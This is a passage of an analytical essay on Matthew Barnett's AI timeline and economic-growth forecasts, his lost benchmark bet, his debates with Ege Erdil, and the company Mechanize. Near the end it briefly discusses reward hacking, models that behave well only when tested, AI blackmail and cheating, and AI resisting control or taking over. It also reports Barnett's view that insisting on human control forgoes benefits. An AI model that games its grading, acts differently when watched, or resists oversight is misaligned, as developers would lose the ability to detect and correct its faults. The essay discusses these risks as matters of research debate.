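Thomas Larsen, another reader, objected that the 10 million workers would all work on AI research rather than be scattered across the economy, and that each improvement in algorithms would make the next one easier. Finnveden added that there were probably fewer than 100,000 machine-learning researchers in the world, so this would multiply the field a hundredfold. Developers would have to teach the AI each skill only once, and humans could do whatever physical work was left.

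Barnett answered that regulation and weak robotics would still cause delays, but conceded that AI would only need to automate the bottlenecks in building chip factories and that he might be too conservative. He could have given a better reply based on his own account of algorithmic progress. Running 10 million AI researchers would use every AI chip in the world and leave none for the experiments he thought they would need. If good algorithms come from insight rather than experiments, Larsen and Finnveden are right, and the number of chips is a poor guide to how soon AI could become dangerous or extremely capable. The number of chips would still limit how soon the world economy could grow by 30%.

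A third reader proposed using all the chips for one training run, which would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in four months. Barnett thought this unrealistic because a single company could gather at most about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the US government perhaps 10²¹. He considered a 10²⁹ FLOP run implausible within four years, even with government money.

Another critic asked why training an AGI should bring 30% growth. The critic suggested that the first AGI might be very expensive and uneven, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. It might need years or decades of improvement before it had a noticeable effect on the economy. The critic was probably Ted Sanders, who wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) with Ari Allyn-Feuer. Their paper draws the same distinction, and multiplies the probabilities of many steps they consider necessary to get a figure below 1%. The critic was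 looking forward to setting up a bet with Barnett, but their exchange doesn't include any terms or a result.

Barnett admitted that the essay had neglected this step and said that the long tail of his distribution allowed for it. He doubted that cost would be a serious obstacle, because a model using as many operations as the brain would already cost about as much as human wages. Intellectual work might need only the equivalent of the cerebral cortex, which he put at about a fifth of the brain's computation. He suspected that the brain is 2 to 10 times larger than it needs to be, because natural selection limited the length of childhood and so the time available to train it. This is a reasonable answer about cost, but it doesn't address the unevenness of AI's abilities. If an economy needs many complementary tasks, as Barnett argues, a system that fails at a few of them could hold back growth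 for a long time.

### Earlier forecasts and a lost bet

Barnett had earlier been much more skeptical. In 2021 he gave three reasons to expect long timelines: new technologies take decades to spread, people overestimate how general current AI is, and regulation slows things down. He found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, he discussed how her report converts a compute requirement into a date. A March 2022 tweet, quoted in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, sums up his objection that the report finds transformative AI likely this century because it assumes hardware and algorithms will keep improving quickly for many decades.

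This criticism applies less to his own framework. Cotra's distribution gave meaningful probability to requirements as high as 10⁵⁰ FLOP, which developers could reach only after a very long period of progress. To reach 10³² FLOP, they would need the trends to last for about a decade.

Barnett was skeptical of short AGI timelines, and in April 2022 he and Besiroglu offered to bet money against them. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favor for 2030. Four were scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run of more than 10³⁰ FLOP or $1 billion, a robot that could reliably do the dishes, and self-driving software from Tesla that made fewer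 than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted the bet, one for each date. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed in December. They were right to concede, because by the end of 2025 models had scored above 90% on the MATH test and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Barnett blamed the loss more on careless choices in designing the bet than on surprising progress. When he finally read the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% were routine exercises. He still defended the bet's dishwashing robot condition.

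Most of Barnett's change of mind came before the 2023 essay, and his December 2022 post, *Updating my AI timelines*, explains it. ChatGPT convinced him that reliable reasoning over long sequences was an easier problem than he had thought. He had also built a timelines model with a median of 2037, which he trusted more than his intuition, and had come to expect larger training budgets and a shorter regulatory delay. His median for a radical transformation of the human condition moved from around 2070 to 2047, while his median for AI that does very well on college exams moved only from about 2030 to 2025.

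Barnett's lost bet is better evidence about his benchmark forecasts than about his growth forecasts, because he had insisted from the start that there was a huge gap between AI doing well on tests and AI reshaping the economy.

### The record to December 2026

The world has not come close to meeting any of Barnett's three conditions. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year since the essay, energy use has grown more slowly, and more than 8 billion people are alive. This is consistent with the 1% probability he gave for the four years to May 2027, and with his willingness to bet against 30% growth in each year from 2023 to 2026. But it is weak evidence for the framework, because almost any economist would have made the same prediction. Epoch AI's model has not failed either, since its current version gave a 10% chance of a sufficient training run by 2025.

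The number of AI chips has grown greatly since 2023. Nvidia's revenue has multiplied over that time, and most of it comes from data centers. Its data-center sales in a single year now exceed $75 billion, the most Barnett thought all the AI chips in the world could be worth in 2023.

If Nvidia sold $400 billion of data-center hardware in a year, his method, with an allowance for cheaper compute, would give about 170 million human-equivalent workers. The true number would probably be less than half that, because the sales would include networking equipment and Barnett doubted that an H100 reaches even half the speed he assumed. But if each of 80 million workers were worth ten to a hundred humans, as he allowed, together they would equal 0.8 to 8 billion people. His argument held for the period he applied it to. With sales on that scale, it would no longer rule out a rapid transformation if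 the necessary software were developed, although adoption would still take time.

Training runs have grown at close to the faster of the two rates. Public estimates put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, among the largest known runs at the time. That is 25 times the compute of GPT-4, which was released 2.3 years earlier, so compute grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Extrapolating the trend predicted spending far better than the forecasters' judgment did. Even allowing for cheaper hardware, Grok 4 must have cost about twelve times as much to train as GPT-4, whereas 20% annual growth, the top of the experts' range in the tournament, would have raised the cost by only half.

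Barnett's bolder remarks did less well. After publishing the essay, he became "a little more bullish" on the possibility of a 10²⁸ FLOP run before 2026 and a 10³⁰ FLOP run before 2030. The largest publicly estimated runs of 2025 used about a twentieth of the first figure. To get from Grok 4's training compute to 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2029, developers would have to increase training compute more than fivefold every year, which is faster than the trend.

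Barnett's caution about robots looks sound so far. He said he would be more impressed by robots that handled many kinds of tasks in unpredictable surroundings, reliably and at human speed, and he did not expect them before the end of the 2020s. Carmakers have tried humanoid robots in their factories, but on narrow jobs in fairly controlled surroundings.

The requirement itself remains largely untested. If compute and algorithms have both kept to the faster pace, the largest training runs are now passing about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2023 terms, the bottom of Barnett's two-in-three range. He gave roughly a 15% chance that this would be enough to train transformative AI, and expected the resulting economic growth to come at least a year later. At that pace, developers would not reach his central estimate until late 2029, so slow economic growth in 2026 is not yet evidence against the requirement.

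## Barnett's later position: broad automation and Mechanize

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a podcast in which Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil argued about when AI will transform the economy. Barnett had some of the shortest timelines at the institute and Erdil had the longest. Erdil and Barnett gave these medians, in years from 2025:

| Milestone | Barnett | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | 10–15 | about 35 |
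| AI that can do any job people could do remotely | no figure | about 30 |
| AI capable enough for 30% growth | 10–15, perhaps less | no figure |
| Economic growth above 30% a year | about 20, perhaps slightly more | no figure |

Barnett's date for explosive growth hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, his median for transformative AI, by which he mainly meant 30% growth, was 2045. In 2025, his median for 30% growth was 2045 or slightly later. His capability date of 2035 to 2040 is for an earlier event, so it doesn't mean his timelines had shortened.

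In 2023 he had explained the lag by stressing regulation and other delays. Now he also said that he would be only 70–80% sure of 30% growth even if AI matched humans at everything and ran on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 75%, his forecast for 30% growth reaches even odds only when he is 67% sure that the capability exists, which is some years after his median date for the capability.

Erdil agreed that models had improved enormously at mathematics and programming, but he saw no comparable trend in "agency", the ability to carry out a plan and change it when something unexpected happens. One of his examples was a puzzle with ten files, one of which contains a password worth $3. Opening a file costs $1 and finding the password takes five or six attempts on average, so the sensible choice is not to play. The models of the time usually played and lost money. Because he had no trend to extrapolate, Erdil relied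 on a very uncertain guess based on how much computation evolution might have needed.

Barnett accepted most of these examples but expected developers to fix the weaknesses. He argued that AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and then mathematical reasoning, and that if only a few such abilities remained, they might take another 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that the first three had taken about nine orders of magnitude of additional compute, and that developers would add only a little more than three by 2030. At that rate, AI would gain one more ability by the end of the decade, and Erdil suspected that several were missing.

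Barnett thought much of his disagreement with Erdil was about transfer, meaning how far learning in one area helps a model in others. Language models had already shown far more transfer than he once expected. The two had also started with different expectations. Before studying AI, Erdil might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, while Barnett would have said it would come in the late 21st century.

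Events since then favor Barnett. Erdil had said rapid progress in agency would change his mind, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But this is weaker evidence about jobs with vague goals, because programs are easy to test automatically.

### The argument for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett gave different dates, but both expected AI to matter mainly by doing ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they accepted that AI doing only research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but argued that the same AI would create more value by doing everything else. They were challenging the idea, popularized by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a data center" that transforms the world through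 research.

They start from American labor productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, private R&D accounts for 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public R&D, based on work by Fieldhouse and Mertens. By these estimates, R&D produced about a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

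This accounting understates the role of research, because new technology is part of why firms buy more equipment. In the standard growth model, if 1% more labor raises output by 0.6% (Erdil and Barnett's figure), a 1% gain in overall efficiency eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7%. The 0.4 points from research then become 0.67, which is still only 35% of the growth. Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if research caused all gains in efficiency, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labor.

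Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could take over research before it takes over ordinary jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, but for only one of the five most important. Researchers also have to handle samples, operate instruments, coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project coherent as the results come in. Most office jobs need the same agency and long memory, and AI in 2025 was bad at both. An AI that could do everything a researcher does could therefore do most other jobs too.

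Medical scientists are an example that suits Erdil and Barnett's argument, but AI researchers work almost entirely at a computer and can test many of their ideas automatically. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, was doing a growing share of their research and had solved famous open problems in mathematics, while the United States had no mass unemployment. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it could fully take over research. AI has done neither so far, but it has advanced further in some kinds of research than in most ordinary jobs, the opposite of the order they predicted.

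### Could AI research speed itself up?

The order matters because AI research could start the feedback loop that Barnett's readers raised in 2023, in which each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that if researchers' effort were the only input, this loop had about an even chance of continuing to accelerate. Erdil and Barnett think it would probably stall for lack of compute to run experiments, but Barnett had not given his readers this reply.

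How soon the loop would stall depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, if thinking contributes a share *s* of research at the start and then becomes unlimited while experiments stay fixed, research speeds up by at most

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ is 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, and *s* at one half, research could go at most about five times faster. With σ at 0.9 the limit is about 500 times, and with σ at 1 or above there is no limit.

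Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so their conclusion depends on an analogy with factories. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would loosen the limit. They would help less if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the biggest gains appear only at large scale.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, objects that AI does not have to automate a whole job to matter, because if it does 90% of the tasks, one person can do the work of ten. Erdil and Barnett had anticipated this objection, arguing that researchers had already automated much of their programming without a dramatic acceleration. But they wrote this in 2025, when AI did much less of the work, so their example is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

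Mowshowitz also reviewed Dwarkesh Patel's April 2025 podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which Barnett did not take part. Besiroglu accepted that a runaway loop would be quite likely if AGI arrived by 2027, since that would mean AGI needed relatively little compute. The dispute about the loop is therefore largely about how much compute AGI requires.

### What "gradual" means

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through many tasks and firms over years or decades, with several visible waves of job losses before growth becomes explosive. "Gradual" describes how automation spreads, not the growth that follows.

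Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, puts this into equations. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and the economy invests some of the extra output in more compute. Automation is smooth in GATE by assumption, so the model cannot show whether it will be smooth in reality.

In a 2025 essay on automating remote work, Barnett considers an intermediate stage in which AI can do what people do at a computer but physical work still needs humans. The formula above gives a rough limit on how much this could raise output. With illustrative values of 40% for remote tasks' share of output and 0.7 for σ, unlimited remote labor would multiply output by about 3.3. Spread over ten years, this would add nearly 13 percentage points to annual growth. That is far above Barnett's 5% threshold but well below 30%, and the boost would end unless robots also took over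 physical work.

### Mechanize

On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy". They based the business case on the broad-automation argument, citing the roughly $18 trillion a year that workers earn in the United States and the $60 trillion they earn worldwide. Their backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and Patel. The version of the announcement that Mowshowitz quoted also lists Jeff Dean of Google, whose name no longer appears on the company's page.

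Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments to the leading AI developers and does not train models itself. An environment is a simulated workplace in which a model does a task, such as adding a feature to an application or finding a bug, and software grades the result. The company is starting with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

Public information about Mechanize's finances is poor. According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, the company has 30 to 50 employees and announced in April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. SignalBase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round* gives the same amount but lists different investors. Competitors have raised much more in single rounds. Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A*, reported in March that Deeptune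 had raised $43 million, and Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported that Bespoke Labs had raised $40 million.

Mechanize also recruits for work closer to AI research. A job advertisement preserved in Hirebase's *Machine learning engineer* is for someone to build environments that automate machine-learning engineering, with the aim of accelerating AI progress. Hirebase is an unreliable source that wrongly describes Mechanize as a robotics business, but if the advertisement is genuine, the company is helping to build the feedback loop that its founders doubt will cause runaway progress.

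### From compute to data

Selling training tasks is consistent with Barnett's earlier view. He ranked compute above data, but in 2023 he made an exception for tasks with few good examples. Many office tasks fit that exception, because the internet contains a vast amount of finished writing and code but few records of people working through a long project.

In the podcast, Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of such records could easily give existing models the agency they lacked. Barnett suggested recording people at work and training a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeds. The model could then practice in environments like Mechanize's, and developers could train it on its successful attempts. This uses compute to produce new training data, because the model generates its own examples as it practices.

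Barnett did change his mind about where scarce data limits automation. In 2023 he had worried about it mainly in robotics, but Mechanize is a bet that it also holds back information work. By 2025 he had tried Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, and watched it get stuck in loops on pages that he thought a chatbot could have explained how to navigate. He did not know why the model failed to apply its knowledge, but pre-training had left a larger gap between knowledge and performance than GPT-4's test results had led him to expect.

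The choice of business is weak evidence of which input matters more overall, because three people can start a company that designs training tasks but cannot build a data center to compete with OpenAI's.

### From misalignment to full automation

Barnett ended his 2023 essay by raising the danger of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Two years later he co-founded Mechanize, which aims to bring about the benefits of full automation "as soon as possible". His predicted dates had barely changed, so they cannot explain the difference. His podcast comments about AI's values and human control explain more of it.

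Barnett argued there that language models, judged by their behavior, are kinder and more thoughtful than a typical person. In his view, people who still prefer human values are biased toward humans. Safety researchers once expected it to be very hard to specify what people want precisely enough for a machine to act on it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 showed otherwise, because it acts on users' wishes as well as describing them.

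He also sees little reason to expect a war between humans and AIs, since war is expensive and countries with different values usually do better by bargaining. He does not assume that all AIs would be on the same side. He regards human control mainly as a means to other things people want, and thinks that insisting on it would mean giving up enormous benefits, such as expanded minds.

Barnett thought it reasonable to believe that AGI could push wages below what a person needs to buy food, because AI labor would become abundant while land stayed scarce. He said people could still live well on investments, government payments or charity. Mechanize's founders left this risk out of their launch announcement, where they wrote of "much higher standards of living".

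In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller doubts that people would live well once governments no longer needed their labor. Mowshowitz expects people to lose their capital over time, because property rights have never been secure in the long run. These objections are serious because Barnett is counting on people to keep an income they could no longer earn, and he named nothing that would guarantee it.

In October 2025, the three founders defended their work in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. Inventors often find the same thing independently, as Charles Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process for smelting aluminum. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that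 offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. The founders put full automation in the same class as nuclear weapons because a tool that assists a worker still needs the worker, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms by themselves.

Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He also points out that governments subsidized renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and thinks investors could do the same for AI that assists people. The wheel is good evidence against a fixed order of inventions. Renewable energy is weaker evidence, because it spread once it became cheap, and nobody knows whether AI that needs a human partner can stay competitive. Kulveit adds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the founders ignore the possibility that civilization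 will get better at coordinating.

Even if full automation is inevitable, the founders still need to show that sooner is better. They concede that governments may be able to delay a technology, and a few more years could matter a lot to people trying to make AI safe. The founders' main reasons for wanting automation sooner are material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of people alive today. Besiroglu and Erdil made a similar case to Patel. According to Mowshowitz, they were unsure whether acceleration makes a good outcome more likely, but gave extra weight to people who would die during a delay.

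In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI catastrophe by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book compares training with evolution, which gave humans hard-to-predict tastes, such as a love of ice cream. The founders answer that evolution acts only on genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so developers can predict the result much better. They add that the bad behavior the book lists, such as blackmail and cheating, looks human rather than alien. They also expect AI to pass through many stages at which it can sometimes resist control but could not take over the world, which would give developers time to find and fix problems.

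But the founders name reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without properly doing the task, as one of the more plausible risks. This complicates their belief that "you do get what you train for", because the grading, which Mechanize sells, may reward behavior that developers didn't want. Developers also have to notice problems to fix them as they arise, which is harder if a model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them.

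Mechanize's critics disagreed about what kind of AI it was helping to build. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed Mechanize as a step toward specialized AI and away from superintelligence. Richard Ngo replied that completing long projects, coordinating with others and changing priorities are among the most general skills.

Mowshowitz thinks starting Mechanize made sense given the founders' beliefs, especially that superintelligence is far away. He reports that Besiroglu and Erdil told Patel they did not expect AI to do everything a remote worker can until 2040 to 2045. He does not give their estimates separately, and the range is sooner than the 30 years Erdil had given in March. If they are right, automating office work mostly brings useful services sooner, but if superintelligence is close, it leaves less time to prepare. This defense works less well for Barnett, whose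 median for sufficiently capable AI was 2035 to 2040 or earlier, so he has to rely more on his belief that AI will have good values.
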